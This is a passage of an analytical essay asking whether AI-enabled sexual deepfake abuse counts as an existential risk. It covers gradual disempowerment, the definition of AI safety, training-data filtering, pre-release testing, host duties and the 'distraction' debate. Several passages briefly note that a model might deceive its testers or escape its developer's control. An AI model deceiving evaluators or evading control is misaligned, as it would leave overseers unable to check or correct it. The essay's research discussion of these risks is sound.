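In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow route to catastrophe that people often mention alongside Kasirzadeh's. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of the economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

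If AI does most of the work better and more cheaply, firms and states no longer depend on people. Firms that keep people in charge lose to competitors. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing their say over what the economy produces. In a worse outcome, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

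This supports the claim that an existential catastrophe could come gradually, but gives little support to the claim that present harms would cause one. The cause is AI replacing human workers and decision-makers, which could happen even if every product were lawful. A government could eliminate deepfake abuse without slowing this process.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides into disaster without serious opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, while real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend, because people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. In Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, for example, citizens resist, but this only leads governments to watch them more closely.

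Jedlička's criticism is somewhat too sweeping. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks at what point corrective feedback would stop working, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why competition might defeat attempts to resist. But Jedlička is right that they understate the role of resistance. He also thinks that conflict provoked by the expectation of advanced AI could be among the worst disruptions, so his point about resistance doesn't imply that the future is safe.

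### From a deepfake to a weaker society

Kasirzadeh, like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, treats deepfakes as a form of disinformation and does not discuss sexual ones. Bales comes a little closer to Harris's example when he mentions that AI could help blackmailers by exposing private information. Anyone who wants to connect deepfake abuse to existential risk therefore has to build most of the chain themselves. The most promising version has five links:

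| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes make some women speak less or leave public life | Testimony, including Rana Ayyub's account of censoring herself, and reports of deepfakes targeting women in politics and journalism; no good estimate of how often women withdraw |
| Parliaments, newsrooms and campaigns lose people they cannot easily replace | Conjecture |
| These losses make institutions less competent or less trusted | Conjecture, with a plausible mechanism |
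| Weaker institutions respond worse to pandemics, wars or climate change | Some evidence from Covid-19, mostly about distrust and false information |
| A poor response turns a crisis into an irreversible catastrophe | Conjecture, with no historical example |

The early steps in this chain are weak. A journalist who censors herself may stay in her job, and if she leaves, someone else may do it equally well. The effect on institutions would be larger if abusers targeted women who investigate or criticise powerful people, because silencing one reporter could then allow a corrupt official to stay in office for years. That could matter a great deal in one country without measurably affecting humanity's chances of survival.

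The Covid-19 evidence also fits the chain imperfectly. It concerns people who distrusted health authorities or believed false stories about vaccines. It applies here only if deepfake abuse noticeably reduces public trust or the quality of public information, and the table's middle links include no evidence that it does.

Blackmail might lead to catastrophe in fewer steps. During an international crisis, someone might threaten a minister or a general with a fake sexual video, and a single bad decision at such a moment could do more damage than thousands of people withdrawing from social media. This is also conjecture, and the liar's dividend would help the target, because the public increasingly knows that such videos can be fake.

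Deepfake abuse is also unlikely to build up unnoticed. The Grok images provoked protests and government investigations within weeks, the kind of resistance that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios.

### Does every social problem count?

If anything that weakens trust or distracts governments is a risk factor, then bad schools, divisive television and high rents may all qualify. Researchers already apply the idea to a wide range of harms. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh to argue that falling shared prosperity and impaired learning could cascade into catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists mass unemployment and enfeeblement among its accumulative risks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the word "accumulative" to harms from repeated daily use of chatbots, though it presents these as mechanisms to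 investigate and does not assume that such use is harmful.

Kasirzadeh limits her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks and says that not all social risks have existential implications. But she leaves open where the critical threshold lies and how to measure it. Without a threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, because a society that copes well for decades might be resilient or might be close to collapse. In reply to a similar worry, she says that complexity is a reason for better monitoring, and proposes that separate bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Those bodies would still need to know what level of harm should alarm them.

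A better defence is that risk factors differ in size. Doctors recognise hundreds of risk factors for heart disease but don't treat them all alike, because researchers have measured how much smoking or high blood pressure raises the danger. Someone could accept that high rents and deepfake abuse both add to existential risk and still ignore them when deciding how to prevent it, if their contributions are tiny. This answers the objection in principle, but nobody has measured those contributions. Calling something a risk factor is therefore a reason to study it but, for now, a poor reason to redirect funding.

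### The threat that stays private

Suppose that the woman in Harris's example gives in to her partner, he never shares the images, and nobody else finds out. She may lose her freedom, but no institution loses a member and no voter sees a fake, so her abuse does not set off the events that could lead to catastrophe. On the accumulative view, her case contributes almost nothing to existential risk, because what matters is how the threat affects everyone else. Harris wanted her audience to consider what it meant for the woman herself.

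Supporters can answer that their view adds a reason to act on present harms and keeps the existing one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that present harms may increase existential risk "over and above" the damage they already do. A government that accepts this can still help a victim of deepfake abuse for her own sake.

The made-up pandemic example suggests that the added reason might carry little weight. In that example, distrust raised existential risk by one in 5,000. If deepfake abuse caused a thousandth of that increase, it would raise the risk by one in 5 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, that amounts to 1,640 expected deaths over the century. By comparison, if one case of abuse weighs 1/40 as much as a death, as in the earlier comparison of two programmes, the 1.2 million child victims in UNICEF's estimate for a single year weigh as much as 30,000 deaths.

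On these figures, the direct harm to children in one year is about 18 times as great as the effect on humanity's survival over a hundred years. Counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives reverses the result, because a risk of one in 5 million then means an expected loss of 2 billion lives. So the accumulative argument adds much to the case against deepfake abuse only for people who give great weight to future generations and believe the conjectural links in the chain.

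The accumulative view could even distort the help that victims get. A government that ranked cases by their effect on existential risk would protect a threatened minister before a threatened shop worker, even if the shop worker were in much greater danger. Supporters can avoid this by using the view to decide which large-scale trends to study, while the police decide whom to help first by how much danger each victim faces.

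## The view that AI safety should cover all serious harms without calling them existential

Harris's conclusion that AI safety should cover the full spectrum of AI risk does not depend on the accumulative view or on the word "existential". Many people who accept the conclusion without calling all serious harms existential also say that the same methods can protect people from both present harms and catastrophes, though this is truer of some methods than of others.

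### A definition based on harm

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give the fullest defence of this position in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Existential risk is then one kind of harm the field deals with, and the term keeps its narrow meaning.

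The main rival to the broad definition is what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. They think many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but follow the rival one in practice. For example, safety researchers discuss their work on the AI Alignment Forum, a website whose main stated reason for existing is that powerful AI with the wrong goals may pose the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

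They judge the definitions by two standards: whether a definition explains why the field's typical projects belong together, and whether using it helps to reduce harm. On the first standard, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that much of it applies to small and large harms alike. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. A definition based on catastrophe would separate two problems that one researcher might solve together.

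Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the second standard by comparing two imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they can prevent, and chooses which experts should advise governments in the same way. The other considers only catastrophic harms from future systems. They expect the first to prevent more harm, because the second discards useful projects before comparing them. They also worry that, under the Catastrophic Conception, companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

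The comparison is a little unfair because it assumes that the first community ranks projects by merit. A real field with a broad remit might follow headlines or study whatever is easiest to measure. Still, a field that wants to prevent harm from AI needs a reason to ignore most of the harm AI causes today. The size of future catastrophes is a reason to rank them highly, but it doesn't justify ignoring present harms.

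The Safety Conception has limits too, because it leaves out work that mainly concerns legitimate power or justice for people who have already suffered harm. For example, it includes designing a model that refuses to undress people in photos, but generally not winning compensation for a victim unless the threat of a lawsuit changes what developers do.

### The policy versions

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, makes a more practical case for a broad mandate. With Balint Gyevnar, she reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to 1 November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. The review probably understates interest in extinction, since much of the writing on it appeared on websites and in preprints. It is good evidence that AI safety research was already broad, but it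 does not show which risks deserve the most work.

Kasirzadeh wants governments to treat AI more like aviation or medicines. Her proposals include mandatory testing and secure data handling in critical settings, a confidential database of near misses, expert bodies that audit models, and public investment in open-source tools for oversight. She answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on superintelligent systems by arguing that aircraft inspections also began crudely and improved over decades of failures. The analogy supports building institutions early, but it fails for extinction because there would be no chance to try again.

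Brauner and Chan (2023) came to a similar position in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, but they started from a concern about extinction. They had helped draft the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They argue that present harms and extinction risk share two root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is a health system's algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The other is that competition and weak accountability push organisations to use AI before they have checked it properly.

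For both kinds of harm, they propose democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety research. They concede that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

Deepfake abuse fits only one of these root causes. An image generator that makes a fake nude image of a woman on request does what its user intends, so research that only makes AI better at following users' instructions does not help her. Her case is more like that of a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. In both, a working system serves a malicious user, and a developer under commercial pressure may have released it without enough safeguards. The claim about shared methods is therefore most plausible for misuse and much less plausible for loss of control.

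### Filtering the training data

Developers train models on huge collections of text and images, mostly from the internet. If they remove dangerous material first, the model never learns it. This matters especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because a developer cannot recall them after release.

The results for biological weapons are encouraging. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text on biology that could help an attacker. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a second program then judged the flagged ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training. The filtered models scored about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on the dangerous material. They also withstood retraining on up to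 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the team tested them with questions about harmless biology related to weapons. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of defence among several.

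The best evidence on sexual images comes from one company's change of policy. Stability AI released the first generation of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, after training it on barely filtered web data. It filtered adult content out of the training data for the second generation, released that November, but appears to have included it again for SDXL, released in July 2023. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched Civitai for sexual images made with each model and found at least 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

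Part of this collapse occurred because few people used the second generation for anything. Users had uploaded 37,075 modified versions of the first generation with sexual tags and only 186 of the second, about 200 times fewer. But the ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report imply that the number of other modified versions also fell, by a factor of about 80. Relative to its popularity, the filtered second generation therefore had about two and a half times fewer sexual versions. The filter's true effect may be larger, since it also drove some users away. One person on Reddit wrote that people had abandoned the model because it could not produce sexual content.

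Filtering looks weaker against a determined abuser. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a proposal to remove images of children from training data, so that a model cannot combine children with the sexual content it has learned from adults. They tried more than 20 automatic detection methods. The best found 94 per cent of the images, which would still leave millions in a collection of billions. They concluded that current methods give limited protection in closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and none in open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at innocent subjects such as playgrounds.

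The Stable Diffusion figures and this result are compatible, because a filter can make abuse much less common without making it impossible. Kamachee and colleagues counted what ordinary users of a website did, while Creţu and colleagues studied what someone willing to make an effort could do.

It makes sense that filtering works better for biology, because knowledge of dangerous pathogens is specialised and a language model can do nearly everything its users want without it. A sexual deepfake relies mostly on ordinary knowledge of what people look like, which an image generator needs for its legitimate uses. Filtering can help prevent both harms, but a developer cannot assume that it will work equally well for both.

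### Testing before release

Anyone who tests for these dangers has to avoid creating them. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues used harmless biology questions, and Creţu and colleagues used pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for illegal images. Both teams had to decide how much they could learn about the real danger from a stand-in. An institute that becomes good at this can use the skill for both kinds of harm.

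Testers of open-weight models also need to examine what a model can do after somebody modifies it, because modified versions cause much of the abuse. Kamachee and colleagues looked for such tests, and for other safeguards, at the developers of ten popular families of open-weight video models. They read the developers' technical reports and licences and wrote to all ten:

| Measure | Developers that reported it, out of ten |
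|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 |
| Suppressing sexual content after training | 0 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 |
| Testing after harmful modification | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Forbidding non-consensual sexual images in the licence | 5 |

Only one developer replied, and its brief email is the source of one of the two reports of filtering and one of the two reports of testing. Some of the ten developers may have done more than they published in English. But the most common measure, a licence clause, is also the weakest, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

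Kamachee and colleagues also compared how often the ten families came up in sexual and general forums on Reddit. Two of them, Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86 per cent of the results in the sexual forums and 40 per cent in the general ones. The difference was smaller on Civitai, where Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos they counted and 91 per cent of the others. Its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity. The counts include consensual sexual content, so they are only a proxy for abuse.

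Alibaba, one of the two developers that reported filtering, said in a single sentence that it had removed inappropriate content from all its training data. Although it evidently did not remove enough, that sentence would have satisfied a rule that only required developers to filter. A regulator would therefore do better to test what the finished model can produce.

Testing for loss of control is harder than testing for deepfake abuse. *What Is AI Safety?* reports a common worry that observing a model's behavior will not be enough as models act more independently, since a model might deceive its testers. Researchers therefore also try to understand the computations inside models. This work could one day improve image models too, but tests for deepfake abuse don't require it, because an image generator has no reason to hide what it can draw.

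### Open-weight models and the least skilled abusers

Some experts doubt that safeguards on open-weight models are very effective. In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. Open models can already produce realistic sexual images of people who never consented, and nobody can withdraw the copies of those models. He concludes that policy has to deal with the effects of misuse.

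Kamachee and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that many abusers are teenagers with few technical skills, and that a small obstacle may stop them. They compare deepfake abuse to piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined users could still find the material. The comparison is imperfect because deepfake abuse, unlike piracy, has no legal substitute, but it does show that people respond to inconvenience.

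Rescorla limits his claim to sophisticated users, so both positions can be right, but they have different implications for different harms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model and a safeguard stops 900 of them. If each would have abused one woman, the safeguard spares 900 women. If each would instead have had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills millions, a catastrophe is almost certain without the safeguard. With it, the chance is still about 63 per cent, because only one of the remaining 100 people needs to succeed.

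If each person's chance of success were tiny and the 900 were as capable as the 100, the safeguard would also cut the total risk of catastrophe by nearly 90 per cent. But the 900 would probably be less capable, because safeguards mostly stop the least skilled people, who can make plenty of deepfakes but are unlikely to build a working weapon. A safeguard good enough for deepfake abuse may therefore be far too weak for biological weapons.

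### Duties on hosts and apps

Most people who make sexual deepfakes use an app or download a model that somebody else has adapted, rather than training their own. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a policy paper from the campaign group ControlAI, gives this as the reason for regulating the whole supply chain. Billions of people could make a deepfake, but only a few groups build the underlying models, and a limited number of companies distribute them or rent out computing power.

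Miotti and Wasil would let victims sue and would hold each company liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to show that users cannot easily get around their safeguards. Distributors and computing companies would have to watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. Others have proposed the same customer checks for computing companies to guard against more extreme misuse. The checks would miss anyone who runs a model at home, a common practice with image generators but much less common with the largest language models.

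A law imposing such duties would need to cover every large host and set deadlines, because a duty on one host mostly moves the problem to another. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, banned models that imitate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to non-consensual AI pornography. But users had archived more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to another host, Hugging Face. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Hugging Face's own rules forbade such content, and Hawkins and colleagues had also found that many models on these sites broke the sites' rules.

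Hosts could also refuse to distribute language models that people have adapted for weapons research. But leaving such a model online for five months would matter much more, because a single download by someone competent might be enough.

### The deepfake supply chain letter

An open letter of 21 February 2024, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", is the clearest sign that people can work on both kinds of harm. Its signatories asked governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, even of fictional children, and to punish anyone who knowingly creates or helps to spread harmful deepfakes. They also wanted developers and distributors to be required to prevent their products from producing such material, and held liable if their safeguards were too easy to get around. Two days later, the letter had more than 850 signatories, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence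 Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024).

The lead author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. PR Newswire's *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement nine months earlier, among the organisations that helped prepare or promote the letter. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, all known for their work on extreme risks, promoted it by email.

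Yoshua Bengio signed both the extinction statement and this letter, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio co-signs statement calling for new laws to combat deepfakes*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of existential risk research, signed the letter too, according to Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation*. Global News reports that Joy Buolamwini, who rejects the idea that AI systems by themselves pose an existential risk, was also an early signatory. She and Bengio could sign the same text because it made no claim about extinction. Critch said in the press release that deepfakes were harming "individuals, communities, and the functioning of democracy", which is close to Harris's list, but the release never calls the harm existential.

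The campaigns around the letter are better evidence of commitment than the signatures, since signing takes only a minute. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* ran from December 2023 to June 2024, produced draft British and American laws, and won the support of 64 British legislators. Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* describes a coalition with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Equality Now. In October 2024 the coalition was still asking American lawmakers to hold AI developers liable, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024).

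A good law on deepfakes would benefit victims whatever its supporters hoped to do next. A sceptic might still suspect that these groups saw deepfakes as a popular issue they could use to establish that developers are liable for what their models do, which would also help against catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute did promote an opinion article by one of its staff headlined "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe".

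Their priorities may have affected the drafting, though. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), a policy text published three weeks before the letter, defines deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos that a reasonable person would mistake for real. The letter's press release uses a similar test. This test suits fraud and political disinformation better than sexual images, which harm the woman shown even if everyone knows they are fake. Under a strict reading, the pictures that Grok posted under its own name might not count. A lawyer could reply that the test concerns how realistic the picture looks, but a law meant to protect victims should not leave this unclear.

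### Where the methods part

Some safeguards serve only one side of the comparison:

| Safeguard | Deepfake abuse | Help with biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Reduces casual abuse | Promising in small models | Unclear what to remove |
| Testing before release | Useful and fairly simple | Useful, but needs specialists | Useful, but a model might deceive its testers |
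| Duties on hosts and apps | Useful against casual users | Weak if one copy is enough | Little use if the developer itself loses control |
| Rules triggered by training compute | Miss most of the tools | Cover the most capable models | Cover the likeliest systems |
| Takedown duties | Limit the spread of images | Almost no use | No use |

Training compute is the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Regulators like it because they can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Systemic risk here means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

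Deepfake abuse tools usually fall far below a computing threshold like the EU's. Creţu and colleagues report that adapting an existing image model typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. Even a top data-centre chip, at roughly 10^15 calculations a second, would perform fewer than 4 × 10^18 in that time, less than one two-millionth of the EU's threshold. A threshold low enough to cover the adapted models would also cover students' coursework. Rules based on what a product does, or what its maker advertises it for, are a better way to regulate these tools.

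Rules for frontier models could sometimes cover deepfake abuse too, as with Grok. But a regulator who checked Grok only for help with weapons and signs of deception would have missed its undressing feature.

Takedown duties have the opposite limitation. They start when somebody reports an illegal image, and they work because removing the image reduces the number of people who see it. A website cannot delete a system that has escaped its developer's control, so protection against that danger has to come earlier, through secure computers, limits on what the system may do by itself, and a developer's willingness to stop training.

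ControlAI's record illustrates the division. In November and December 2023 it campaigned against exempting foundation models, the large models on which developers build many products, from the EU AI Act. The resulting special rules applied to models above a compute threshold and would have done little about nudification apps. ControlAI needed a separate campaign to address those apps, with different proposals and, by its own account, allies mostly from outside the AI risk field. Since March 2025 it has campaigned against the development of superintelligence, which deepfake laws would do little to prevent.

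### Can a field that covers everything set priorities?

Critics of the broad definition may object that a field responsible for every harm from AI has no priorities. An official with a mandate for "AI safety" could fulfill it by spending her whole budget on bias in hiring software. A company could likewise advertise its work on AI safety when all it had done was block requests for nude pictures, which costs much less than delaying a powerful model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the reverse worry, about companies that talk only of distant catastrophes.

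Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that under their definition, work on catastrophic harms loses only its automatic priority. It will still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it does not, but their definition does not depend on this. A researcher who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives could adopt the Safety Conception and still rank extinction above everything else.

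This reply answers the objection, but it also limits how much the definition can help victims. Including deepfake abuse in the definition means that the field will consider it, and that people who understand the abuse can argue for work on it when governments consult experts, but it does not guarantee funding. A field that ranked projects strictly by expected harm could include deepfake abuse in its definition and still rank it last every year.

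One way around this is for a field to have several programmes, each with its own budget, and to rank projects only within each programme. A government might give most of an institute's money to extreme risks and a smaller, fixed share to deepfake abuse, with a third budget for filters and tests that help with both. It would still have to justify the shares, and so face the disagreements about future generations and tiny probabilities, but only when it set the budgets.

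Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which is hard to reconcile with having separate programmes. Merging the teams makes sense for data filtering, where the same engineers can remove sexual images and dangerous biological information, but less sense for work that needs different knowledge. Someone who studies whether a model deceives its testers will rarely also know how an abusive partner uses a threat. A manager who had to judge both kinds of work by one measure would probably neglect whichever it fitted worse.

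## Does talk of extinction draw attention and money from present harms?

A field that covers every harm from AI still has to divide up its money and its experts' time. Many critics think that warnings about extinction from AI have already taken attention, money or laws away from present harms (the "distraction claim"). If they are right, the prominence of existential risk harms victims of deepfake abuse, whether or not the narrow definition is a good one.

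### Who makes the claim

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes the most accusatory version of the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. According to the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, she argues that AI companies stir up fears of extinction to avoid discussing real harms, such as autonomous weapons and the ecological damage from data centres.

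The claim that AI companies talk about extinction to distract from present harms is partly about motives, which are hard to test, and it fits only some of the industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculation about future systems. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint about the Bletchley summit. Companies that dislike rules on frontier models also have a reason to call extinction a distraction.

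*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that talk of extinction draws attention and resources from present harms. The writers, three academics and a Google vice president, think that most people who warn of extinction are sincere. But governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so they focus on the same concerns. Richards and colleagues would let some research on extinction continue, and object only to making it a global priority.

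In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, from the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) blame the neglect of present harms on calculations like Bostrom's, in which future lives outweigh any harm to people alive now. Work on the two kinds of harm could in theory be complementary, they write, but "one framework is designed to override the other". They add that companies can afford to worry about extinction because doing so costs them nothing in the near term.

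Debate about AI agents that might "go rogue" had prompted new calls to pause AI development. In Daily Maverick on 1 November 2026, Janine Deselaers and Janet Heard wrote that the panic "may be a distraction" from violence against women, and asked why the people most affected "are still being asked to wait". They cited a UN Women study in which nearly one in four of the women journalists, activists and human rights defenders surveyed had faced AI-assisted abuse. The study is good evidence that women in public life commonly face this abuse, but it doesn't show that the debate about a pause delayed help for any of them.

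The House of Lords has also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

These writers move freely between several things that talk of extinction might displace. Each needs its own evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
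- Media and search attention: journalists and readers turn away from present harms.
- Funding: donors give less to work on present harms than they otherwise would.
- Legislation: lawmakers pass fewer, later or weaker laws on present harms.

### The argument in premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors reconstruct the argument from critics' statements in the press. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. Another premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

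Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this. They think ChatGPT set off the rush of investment, which then increased fear of existential risk, and they find no evidence that the fear drove the investment. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing risks down. Google took Gemini's image generation of people offline in February 2024 over biased and inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies worry about present harms that damage their brand. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the premise that attention to extinction takes attention from present harms, because attention to one risk from AI may increase attention to others.

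They concede that there could be "some" distraction, in principle and in practice. It is most likely when a company talks abstractly about systems that don't exist yet and openly plays down current harms. Priorities can also conflict. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from training data, which someone worried about extinction may expect to achieve nothing.

Their reply mostly shows that critics have not proved that talk of extinction causes distraction, without ruling it out. The tobacco comparison is also a little beside the point, since executives who would dominate a debate anyway may still find talk of extinction useful in it. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. The analysis still deserves consideration, but his affiliation is a reason to prefer direct tests.

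### Public concern

The best direct test is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. One group saw five headlines, with short introductory texts, about existential threats from AI. Other groups saw five headlines about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the tone would be similar across groups.

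The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table gives the main effects of reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

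| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also strongly distracted people from present harms, the other three rows should show clear falls, but only one number is negative. Whatever they had read, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

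In Study 2, though, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate was +0.11, and its published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore very unlikely among Americans, but a fall of 0.1 is still possible. A small effect in Britain also remains possible, because half of the participants in Study 2 were British and Study 3 had no British participants.

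The experiment measured what people thought minutes after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas the Noema essay is about limited attention. A better test of that argument would make participants divide a fixed budget between risks or choose one of several petitions to sign. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes by impact, which is closer to a forced choice, but their article includes neither figures for the rankings nor a separate result for deepfake abuse.

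These experiments refute the simple claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about present harms, but they did not test for a slow or small effect. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a more careful claim than the article's title.

The experiments also don't show how people who allocate grants or draft bills respond, because they tested ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the contrary argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

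### News and searches

Data on media and search attention are older and weaker. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a comparison from late 2023, a few months after interest in extinction risk surged that spring. It used Google data to estimate how searches for 14 topics rose and fell with searches for existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. The topics included algorithmic bias, lethal autonomous weapons, and well-known critics and their organisations.

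Searches for two of the 14 topics, the linguist Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, rose along with searches for existential risk. Searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" fell slightly, and the other ten topics showed no clear effect. The estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. "Copyright" is also a poor measure, because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. The topics did not include sexual deepfakes.

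Several critics of extinction talk gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. This may only mean that journalists writing about extinction also wanted to quote someone who disagreed. Meredith Whittaker became better known partly for saying that the extinction story was hijacking attention. Readers who followed her for that reason had not necessarily learned anything about wrongful arrests or fake nudes.

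This evidence does not support the claim that talk of extinction draws media and search attention from present harms. The evidence against the claim is also thin, and it predates both the Grok scandal and the 2026 arguments about rogue agents. The Grok scandal shows that a present harm can dominate the news while people are debating extinction, but one scandal is weak evidence about ordinary weeks. A proper study would count stories about deepfake abuse and about extinction over several years, then check whether coverage of the abuse dips after events such as the May 2023 extinction statement.

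### Money

To support AlgorithmWatch's argument, Loi and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to "AI safety research focused on alignment", meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They take the number from an online overview of AI safety funding. But in the overview's passage, as quoted by Longterm Wiki (a reference site that uses AI models to check its entries), $336 million is the funder's total for *all* AI safety since 2017, about 12 per cent of the $2.8 billion it had given away.

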